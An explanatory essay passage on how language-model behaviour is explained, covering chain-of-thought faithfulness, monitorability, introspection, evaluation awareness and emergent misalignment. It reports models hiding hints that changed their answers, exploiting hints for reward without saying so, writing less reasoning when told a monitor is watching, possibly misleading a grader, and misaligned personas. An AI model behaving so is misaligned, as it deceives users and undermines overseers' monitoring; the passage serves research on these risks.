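The model's explanation is a valid proof that the answer is 95. It also partly describes what the model did, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 separately, but neither of the two routes it used involves carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but developed its method of adding during training without anyone describing that method to it.

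The model also used this method in tasks where people would be unlikely to mention addition. The same last-digit feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

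Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix and add them by manipulating the helix. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a model that solves several smaller sums in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes the total's remainders when divided by 2, by 5 and by 10, and the combination of remainders identifies the answer.

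Claude 3.5 Haiku had to answer in one word, so it couldn't calculate in writing first. If it had written out the columns and the carried 1, it might have reached the answer by those steps. The case shows that a model can do something without being able to explain how it did it, but one sum isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

### Hints that change an answer

To find out how often models report the causes of their answers, researchers plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the positions of the correct options (recounted in Young's *Lie to Me*, 2026). The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention it.

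Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt asked them to. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models that had been trained to reason with reinforcement learning. They put six types of hint in multiple-choice questions and looked only at cases where a hint had influenced the answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Further training that rewarded good answers raised these rates a little before they levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

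Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model first answered 498 questions without a hint. It then answered them again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to that option. The disclosure rate is then

$$\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

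Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint or only mentioned it. The rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

Young also measured disclosure with a looser method, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three other models judged the cases without a match.

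| What the hint told the model | Disclosure, Sonnet judge | Disclosure, phrase search first |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

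The sixth hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, so there was no wording for the phrase search to find, and Young left it out of this comparison.

The two results for the professor suggest that the models almost always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the professor's view as their reason. A model might write that an expert favours option B, then give a scientific argument for B, leaving the reader with the impression that it had checked the expert's claim. Its explanation would then mention the expert's view but leave out that this view changed its answer.

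A model's disclosure rate can vary between experiments. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints in this experiment, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more lenient judge.

The hint may also not have caused some of the switches where the model didn't mention it, because a model that is close to evenly split between two options can switch by chance. Moving the wrong option to the top led to a switch in only 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. The written hints did so in 34% of runs, so chance can't explain much of their overall effect. But the hint about an earlier conversation changed only 650 answers. If 186 of those changes happened by chance, and the model's explanations correctly left the hint out, then they mentioned the hint in about half of the cases where it did change the answer, not 35.5%.

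Users who see only the final answer learn less than those who can read the reasoning. A rough keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress what they have recognised. That seems too strong, since the prompt asked the models to select one option, and a short answer normally leaves out most of the thinking behind it.

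Whether a model acknowledges a hint may depend on the hint's effect. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Models can also give false accounts without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with a different line of reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length still did this sort of thing, but less often.

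### When the answer depends on the written steps

Hint experiments test a model's written reasoning where the model needs it least, because it can adopt a hinted answer, such as one attributed to a professor, without working anything out. But harder problems can take more successive steps than a model can perform in the fixed number of layers it has to compute each token. The model then has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the mechanism.

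Researchers can test whether a model used its written reasoning by changing the text. For example, if a model writes out partial products while multiplying two long numbers, and altering one of those products changes the final answer to match, the model was using what it wrote. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them, and Young reports that the effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task. In another approach, the model translates a question into a computer program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The answer then certainly depends on the program, but we still don't know why the model wrote that program.

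Even an incomplete chain of thought can be informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. If a model plans a complicated piece of sabotage in writing, a reader can detect the plan even if the model omits some of what led to it.

A model's written reasoning may omit a cause of its answer even when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about influence (why a model gave an answer) from questions about process (what steps it took). For example, a model comparing two suppliers' bids may need to write out the costs, and every line may contribute to the result. But if the user has mentioned liking one supplier, the model could have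 estimated the costs in that supplier's favour because of the remark, without saying so.

Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks than they used to. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take a student about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes to their architecture. They expect models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

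OpenAI says Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that it did not intend this (Mills, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Recent models are better at leaving out particular content when told to, though 凤凰网 adds that they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told that a monitor was watching. A chain of thought may therefore depend on what the model has been told about who will read it, as well as on the problem. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

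### Reporting an injected concept

If models increasingly reason without writing out their steps, it matters whether they can report what happens inside them. Barez and colleagues treat this as a separate research direction, which they call introspective interpretability. But a convincing report could come entirely from the training data. To rule this out, researchers need to know what is in the activations before they ask the model.

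In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added known patterns to a model's activations to test whether it could report them accurately. One pattern was the difference between the model's activations for text in capital letters and for the same text in lower case. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. At the best layer and injection strength, it detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and it very rarely reported an injected thought when there was none.

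The model named the concept before writing anything about it, so it can't have worked out the answer by reading its own words. Its report must have depended on the altered activations. The model therefore has a real, if unreliable, ability to name an active concept, but naming a concept does not explain what the concept did.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers started the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually called it an accident. But if the researchers also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model seems to have used its earlier activations to decide whether it had meant the word, and then explained a choice it had never made.

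### What people can report about themselves

People can also give false accounts of why they acted. In a 2005 study of what psychologists call choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% including those they reported later. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

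Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their behaviour by picking a plausible cause, without looking inward at all. An onlooker could do this just as well. Šekrst and Geld compare this to language models, which also learn in training to produce words that go with a process, and people then take those words for a report on the process.

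Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon were more hopeful in 1980, arguing that people can reliably report what they are paying attention to, especially if they think aloud while doing a task. Reports become unreliable when an experimenter asks about something people never attended to, such as the effect of an item's position, because they then have to infer the answer. On this view, a shopper who says "this one feels softer" may be accurately reporting what they thought, even though softness can't explain a choice between identical stockings.

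A chain of thought is a little like thinking aloud, and an explanation on request is more like the answers subjects gave Nisbett and Wilson. The first comparison makes the chain of thought look somewhat more reliable than it is, because a model, unlike a person thinking aloud in a laboratory, has been through long training in which only its final answers counted. Still, it helps to explain the results for the professor hint. A model can truthfully report that it considered the professor's opinion, but to report that the opinion changed its answer, it would need to have its answer without the hint. The experimenter can compare the two answers because they ran both versions of the question, while the model has seen only the version with the hint.

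A model might still be able to report what made the difference. Denamganaï's probe could detect the effect of a hint from the activations alone, so at least some of the relevant information is inside the model at the time. Developers could try to train models to report it, using pairs of runs to check the reports. If a model learned to do this, it might be giving its reasons or only predicting its own behaviour well, depending on whether models have reasons at all.

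## Explaining a model by its beliefs, aims and character

People often explain models' behaviour by giving reasons, whether or not models have them. For example, someone might say that a model refused to help kill a frozen process because it took "kill" as a threat. This leaves out the model's aim. The full explanation is that the model believed the user meant to hurt somebody and that it wanted to avoid helping with that. Anyone with that belief and that aim would refuse, so the refusal is no longer puzzling. Philosophers call this a rationalising explanation, and they use "rationalising" neutrally, unlike the critics of surrogate models.

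### How a reason makes an act intelligible

Donald Davidson, whose 1963 account of action is still the usual starting point, held that a reason combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. In one of his examples, someone comes home and flips a switch because they want the light on, and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are two descriptions of the same action, and the person's reason explains it only under the first. Similarly, the threat story makes sense of the refusal when we describe it as declining to help an attacker, but the refusal still looks like a blunder when we describe it as declining to help with a crashed program.

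John McDowell thinks that explanations by beliefs and aims differ in kind from those of natural science. Macdonald, in *The Two Natures*, quotes his contrast between showing that things are roughly "as they rationally ought to be" and showing that an event is an instance of "how things generally tend to happen". Saying that models with a certain training usually refuse requests that begin "Can you help me" is an explanation of the second sort. It gives us reason to expect the refusal but doesn't show that refusing was reasonable. On McDowell's view, the threat story isn't an unfinished version of such an explanation, so Hempel was wrong to look for the missing law.

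McDowell also restricts who can have reasons. A cat can be aware of its prey, but only a creature with language can step back and ask whether its grounds for acting are good. A language model can write such a question and answer it, but having language doesn't settle whether it is then reflecting on its own grounds.

Macdonald doubts that the gap between reasons and science is so wide. Biologists explain traits by their functions, and these explanations involve a standard of success or failure without depending on laws. A trait gets its function from past effects that helped it spread, and Macdonald counts the reinforcement of behaviour as a similar kind of selection. If that is right, some states of a trained network might also have functions, and might fail to perform them. Showing that any of these states are beliefs would take a further argument.

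### Having a reason and acting on it

A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Davidson imagines poisoning a man while wanting both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. Either wish makes the poisoning intelligible, and even the poisoner may be wrong about which wish he acted on. Davidson challenged philosophers who thought that reasons are not causes to say what "because" adds in "she did it because she wanted to spare him". His answer was that the reason caused the action. According to the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, his main argument is that there is no real alternative.

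Davidson didn't think we need a law about reasons to know that one of them was a cause. We can be sure a rock broke a window without knowing any law about which blows break which windows. The laws involved may be physical or neurological and have nothing to do with wishes. So on his view the threat story could be a correct causal explanation even if nobody knew the mechanism, but the belief would have to be one of the causes of the refusal. If the model registered a threat but refused only because of the phrase "Can you help me", the story would be false even though it made sense.

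A wish can cause an action without being the person's reason for it. Suppose a waiter wants to drop a tray, and the wish alarms him so much that his hands shake and he drops it. The wish made him drop the tray, but he didn't drop it for that reason.

Most philosophers have sided with Davidson. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks Davidson's opponents have since met his challenge in more than one way. Capraru's own argument for the causal view is that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a huge coincidence if their reasons didn't cause their actions. This argument is harder to apply to AI models, because we usually infer a model's supposed reasons from the very output we want to explain, so the reasons are bound to fit the output.

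### Patterns that are real if they predict

Daniel Dennett requires less than Davidson does for something to count as having beliefs. We can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics, from its program, or by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett calls the last method the intentional stance. It is by far the easiest but the least exact, since it usually rules out only about nine-tenths of the legal moves.

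Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that beliefs are real in the way that a pattern in noisy data is real. He prints frames of 900 black or white dots, made by repeating ten black dots and ten white ones and then changing some dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A pattern exists if some description is shorter than the list. If a share $p$ of the dots is wrong, and stating the rule takes $r$ bits, an efficient description takes about

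$$r + 900\,H(p) \text{ bits}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The second term is the number of bits needed to record the exceptions. It is about 73 when 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 when 25% are. At 50% it reaches 900, so the rule saves no bits and there is no pattern left. Similarly, "it treats violent words as threats" could be a real pattern in a model's refusals despite many exceptions, and it is far shorter than the full arithmetic.

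Dennett denies that this leaves beliefs without causal power. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it says will affect the crowd more than changing its colour. Anyone can test both predictions without examining people's brains.

But two patterns can fit the same data. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who each attribute a different set of beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the years, though they make different mistakes, and they disagree about whether she will take her own life. Dennett thinks that even her death might not show who was right, because Jones could treat this failure as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what she would order for dinner. This ambiguity may be tolerable in a theory of belief, but it is much less tolerable for a developer deciding whether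 to release a model, since the rare cases that both observers dismiss as noise may include the dangerous ones.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a condition for preferring explanations by beliefs and desires to mechanistic ones, which is that no single mechanism accounts for exactly the same behaviour. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many stimuli. "It wanted food" covers all of this behaviour and nothing else, which no single chemical explanation is likely to do. If a single component of a model accounted for every mistaken refusal and nothing else, explaining those refusals in terms of threats would lose this advantage.

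### Judging a decision without its mechanism

A prisoner rated high-risk by a computer program wants to know whether the rating was justified. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that an explanation in terms of the system's beliefs and aims is often sufficient to judge this, as long as it also predicts the system's outputs much better than chance.

Suppose the program's learned "beliefs" include the rule that offenders over 21 whose offence is more serious than category 8 are high-risk. We can then predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with one category 7 offence will get a low rating. If the program also treats Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, the prisoner has grounds for an appeal without seeing its weights. The program's aim, to assign risk scores, is trivial by comparison. Zerilli makes the same point about the classifier that used snow to tell wolves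 from huskies. The short explanation "It believes that snow means a wolf" is all we need to reject the decision.

Zerilli argues partly from parity between people and machines. When a council bans tall buildings, residents ask what the councillors believed and wanted, not how their brains produced the decision. Brains are at least as hard to follow as neural networks, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine that does an official's job. Zerilli also thinks that prediction constrains explanations of this kind, because the factors we cite should be ones from which we could have predicted the decision, though the beliefs don't have to match anything inside the machine.

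Davidson's challenge is a problem for that last claim. Zerilli accepts that an explanation might cite race when the program uses only factors correlated with it, the mistake ProPublica may have made about COMPAS. He calls such an explanation partly misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. It may be valuable to someone studying discrimination, but a court deciding whether the program used race needs to know which factor made the difference.

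Zerilli names other cases that call for a deeper explanation. Engineers need one to repair a fault. We may also need one when we know what a system "believes" but not what to make of it. One medical system associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. In other cases, nobody can find the reason behind a surprising correlation.

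Zerilli also assumes that the system is acting in good faith. A parole officer may secretly stand to gain from a prisoner's release, but Zerilli thinks that supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples, are too simple to have hidden motives. That is reasonable for a program that produces risk scores, but it doesn't carry over to language models that developers train with rewards. Some suggest that Claude Mythos Preview made its false declaration about macros to mislead a grader. This is unconfirmed, but it can't be ruled out by assuming that such models have no hidden motives.

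The comparison with human officials has another weakness because people already know a good deal about other people. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people fill the gaps in an explanation by imagining what they would have done themselves. In their example, a self-driving car does 50 km/h where the limit is 20, because debris on its camera makes it misread the sign. It then hits a bump and crashes into a wall. Someone told only that the car believed the limit was 50 may assume it would have slowed down on seeing how slowly everyone else was driving. A human driver might have done so, but the explanation gives no reason to think the car would.

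Yet Jacovi and colleagues, like Zerilli, don't insist on an account of what happens inside the model. They count an explanation as effective if the person who receives it finds nothing in further cases that contradicts it, and they point out that people accept one another's explanations on the same terms. But the technician who blamed the word "kill" had also found no contradictions, so the value of finding none depends on how hard anyone has looked for them.

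### Whether Claude Opus 4.6 knew that it was in a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests examines whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair. In a transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and it expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

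This restraint would be intelligible if the model was unwilling to blackmail anyone, or if it recognised a test and wanted to pass. As with the poisoning of Charles, the model could have had both reasons and acted on only one. Only the unwillingness to blackmail would restrain it in real use.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. To measure it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each conversation and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another model judged whether the descriptions expressed awareness of a test, and the researchers counted a conversation as aware if at least one did. Nobody can observe the belief directly, so they made three comparisons between cases where it should be stronger and cases where it should be weaker.

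They first compared tests with real use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 real coding conversations, or 4%. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. They then steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and on a matched prompt that did not. On all six tests they tried, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

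All three results matched the predictions of the belief explanation, and making those predictions didn't require identifying a circuit. Šekrst and Geld object that a simpler state would have produced the same results. A state that tracked only whether a prompt looked artificial or had the format of a benchmark would also be more active in tests than in real use, respond to the steering, and weaken when the prompts became more natural. On their view, the experiments show that something in the model tracks the difference between the conditions, but not that it is a belief about being in a test.

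Some details of the results support this caution. Both of the flagged coding conversations were about designing evaluations, so the measure can flag a conversation about testing even when the model isn't being tested. On the blackmail test, the measure found awareness less often than the model expressed it openly, and even tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. That may be a fault in the measure rather than evidence that the model didn't believe it was being tested. The results also cover only what the descriptions mentioned, so they don't establish whether recognising a test made the model behave better.

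Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as degrees of belief. If each description had an independent 1% chance of suggesting awareness, a conversation would be flagged with probability $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$ when there are 50 descriptions, but about 0.10 when there are ten. They recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

The two stories make different predictions about other cases. In one case, a plainly real student pastes in a question that looks like a benchmark. In another, a casual message appears in a conversation that the model has good reason to think is a test. The belief story predicts more test awareness in the second case, and the format story predicts more in the first. The difference also matters for test design. If the model reacts only to format, more natural prompts would solve the problem, but a model that forms beliefs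 about its situation could still use any other clue to recognise a test.

### Bad advice and a bad character

Character explains behaviour less precisely than a particular belief and aim do. Davidson notes that if we learn that a man cheated his son out of greed, we know he had a reason and roughly what kind, but not exactly what it was. Character also explains a much wider range of behaviour, which makes it a tempting explanation when a model changes in many ways at once.

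In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programming answers with security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, a model asked for quick ways to make money listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

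The researchers looked for the cause with a tool that splits activations into features, comparing the model before and after training. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one, weakly enough that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers. The most powerful, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a role to play. Adding this feature to GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it from the badly trained models made them less malicious.

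The researchers had chosen the features for their ability to corrupt the original model, so it is more informative that subtracting them improved the other models. In their experiments, an increase in the toxic persona feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the test still measured 0% misalignment in those models. Models trained with more bad data began to show misalignment on the test.

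The character story has some successes that don't depend on this feature. It suggests that bad advice in any field should have similar effects, and that how a model learns to give it shouldn't matter much. Wang and colleagues found misalignment in all eight fields, and also when they rewarded a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, for wrong answers instead of showing it examples. Some of the reasoning models wrote in their chains of thought that they were playing a "bad boy" or another unruly persona. But the original discovery came as a surprise, so the story mostly explains the breadth of the effect after the fact.

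The story explains the recovery less well. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. We wouldn't expect a wicked person to reform so quickly, but an actor can drop a part at once, so perhaps it is better to say that training gave the model a role than that it changed the model's character. In a broader set of tests, though, some kinds of misbehaviour still had not fully returned to their original levels.

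*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends the search for personas to three smaller, publicly downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It uses the same two-way test and looks for the steering strength that produces the most misaligned answers within the same 10% limit on incoherent ones. As with the Texas swap, such strong steering may exaggerate a feature's normal effect.

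It is also unclear which character the models took on. Several of the other nine features that Wang and colleagues found relate to sarcasm, and their effects differ. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. Models trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. Models trained on insecure code gave fewer wrong answers and produced more statements about wanting control. No model's mix of misbehaviour matched the effects of any single feature.

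So one observer could say that a model had become a villain, and another that it was writing satire. A villain wants people to follow the bad advice, while a satirist expects them to see through it. We would expect bad advice from either, but different behaviour when a user is about to act on it. Unlike Brown and Jones, researchers can look inside each model and measure which features are active. Even so, Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour, and that they may need to investigate circuits to find out how the features work together.

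## Explaining a behaviour by how training produced it

A training-history explanation traces a model's behaviour to the data it learned from, the rewards it received or a stage of its learning, without describing the computation in the finished model. For example, observers may disagree about whether a model trained on bad advice came to act like a villain or a satirist, but they can agree that the bad advice made the difference, because models trained on correct advice didn't change in this way.

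An explanation of how training produced a behaviour can be fully causal. Researchers can change the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes, as Xue and colleagues did with false refusals. They didn't need to know where in the network the refusals came from. In the same way, a ship's doctor could know that sailors had scurvy because they lacked fresh fruit, long before anyone knew about vitamin C.

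But knowing what in the training data caused a behaviour doesn't tell a developer which part of the network to repair, or a user which change of wording would avoid a refusal. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish why a model gave a certain output from why it developed the behaviour. They accept that answers about single outputs are useful, for example to companies that have to check their products, but consider these answers scientifically limited because they concern one finished model. An account of training can apply to every model that the same process produces. That is a good reason for scientists to study training, but this generality doesn't help a user who only wants to know about one refusal by one model.

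### Cuckoos, tailbones and language models

*Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an article in The Gradient by the AI researcher Naomi Saphra, opens with a belief Europeans held for centuries: that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to have a guest and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. Once biologists asked how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved, the nesting bird seemed to have been tricked. Someone who only watched it feed the chick could have believed either explanation.

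Saphra argues that researchers make a similar mistake when they study only a finished network. They find a pattern that makes sense to them, assume the network uses it, and end up with a just-so story. Biology suggests several other reasons why a structure might be there:

- It may have lost its function, like the human tailbone.
- It may have been a step towards something else, as simple light sensing was for the complex eye.
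- It may be a side effect that never did anything, like much of our DNA.

Saphra gives the example of some language models in which words closely linked by a sentence's grammar also have similar internal representations. This suggests that the models build sentences out of phrases. But in "My uncle drove me to a football match", the words "football" and "match" might have similar representations only because they so often occur together. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more credible for some models because they learn short-range patterns first, and learn long-range ones more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

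Saphra nearly made the same mistake. Saphra's co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points, and the resulting models formed clusters that handled new data differently. The team suspected that training had trapped each model in one cluster. But some models in the worse cluster might just have been slower, and would eventually have reached the better one. So the team examined checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, although some others moved to the better cluster.

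Looking at checkpoints takes little extra work, but it can't replace experiments. Saphra says that causal claims need interventions, and that some simple claims, such as the claim that a neuron responds to a certain property, need no training history. It is also as easy to invent a just-so story about training as one about a neuron.

### Neurons that seem to recognise things

A neuron in an image classifier is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one class of images, such as Labradors, than to the rest. Researchers often measure this with the index

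$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity for all the others. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the index is 0.8. It is tempting to say that the network uses this neuron to recognise Labradors.

Researchers had often found that they could switch off selective neurons without making the network much less accurate. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives two reasons why this evidence is weak. Other neurons may do the same job as the ones removed, and removing neurons from a finished network can't show whether it had to develop selective neurons during training. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training itself, by adding a penalty for selectivity to the quantity that training minimises.

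In a network trained on CIFAR10, a small set of images, cutting average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by only around 2%. In a network trained on another set of images, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. The researchers also checked that the same selectivity hadn't just shifted into combinations of neurons.

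*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) discusses a similar neuron in a language model, the well-known "sentiment neuron", which tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Other researchers later switched it off and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examines why networks develop class-selective neurons if they don't need them. The researchers followed image classifiers through 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers, though not to zero. Switching off the selective neurons in these layers generally harmed performance more early in training than later.

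The researchers then penalised selectivity in these layers, starting at different points in training. A strong penalty from the start made the network clearly less accurate, but the same penalty from the second epoch made little difference. They conclude that the selective neurons in a finished network's early and middle layers are left over from an earlier stage of training when they were useful. They suspect that these neurons first provided a crude shortcut for sorting images, though they don't know how this helped later learning.

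This seems to conflict with the finding that networks can do without selectivity, but the strength of the penalty probably explains most of the difference. In Ranadive and colleagues' experiments too, a mild penalty from the start did little harm. Early selectivity may not be strictly necessary, since networks slowly recovered if the researchers removed the strong penalty after a few epochs. This explanation also doesn't cover the last group of layers, where selective neurons mattered more than randomly chosen ones throughout training.

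How a structure forms during training sometimes supports the obvious explanation of what it does. Induction heads are components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", they help the model predict "C". Barez and colleagues describe how these heads formed in one set of models after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text. When researchers altered the models' design to make the heads easier to form, the improvement came earlier, and single-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never developed, which suggests that the timing was not a coincidence.

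### English questions and Russian answers

Early training checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. One replied in Russian to a distressed message from someone who was drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room.

The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". The word "vodka" was therefore not needed to prompt the Russian reply, though most people would probably guess that it was the cause. The model's activations also indicated Russian before it had read that word. Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing, that a feature associated with Russia became active at "next", in the phrase about the next room. At "sitting", also before "vodka", a tool that describes activations in words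 gave output suggesting that the message was in broken English and probably translated from Russian.

The system card's explanation is that the model had assumed the user's native language was Russian. The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language. Descriptions of the activations mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

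This explanation makes the answer more intelligible, but it doesn't show why the model didn't reply in English. A person who suspects that a stranger writing in English is Russian will normally still reply in English. It is also odd that the model formed such a firm view from so little evidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the cause was faulty data from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example prompts and responses. Perhaps somebody had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would often see English prompts with Russian responses. It could predict the responses better by learning to spot signs of translation and work out the original language. This would explain both the model's attention to small clues and its switch to Russian.

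The researchers later found training data that matched this description. The find is impressive because the guess was specific enough to have failed. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar prediction by Darwin. In 1862 he saw an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and inferred that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach it. Somebody found such a moth more than four decades later.

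### Testing the explanation by training again

Finding the faulty pairs shows that they could have caused the switching, but they may not have been the main cause. A large training set contains many kinds of mistakes, and someone who looks for a particular kind may well find it. The faulty pairs could also have been too few to matter, or the model might have picked up the habit from ordinary multilingual conversations.

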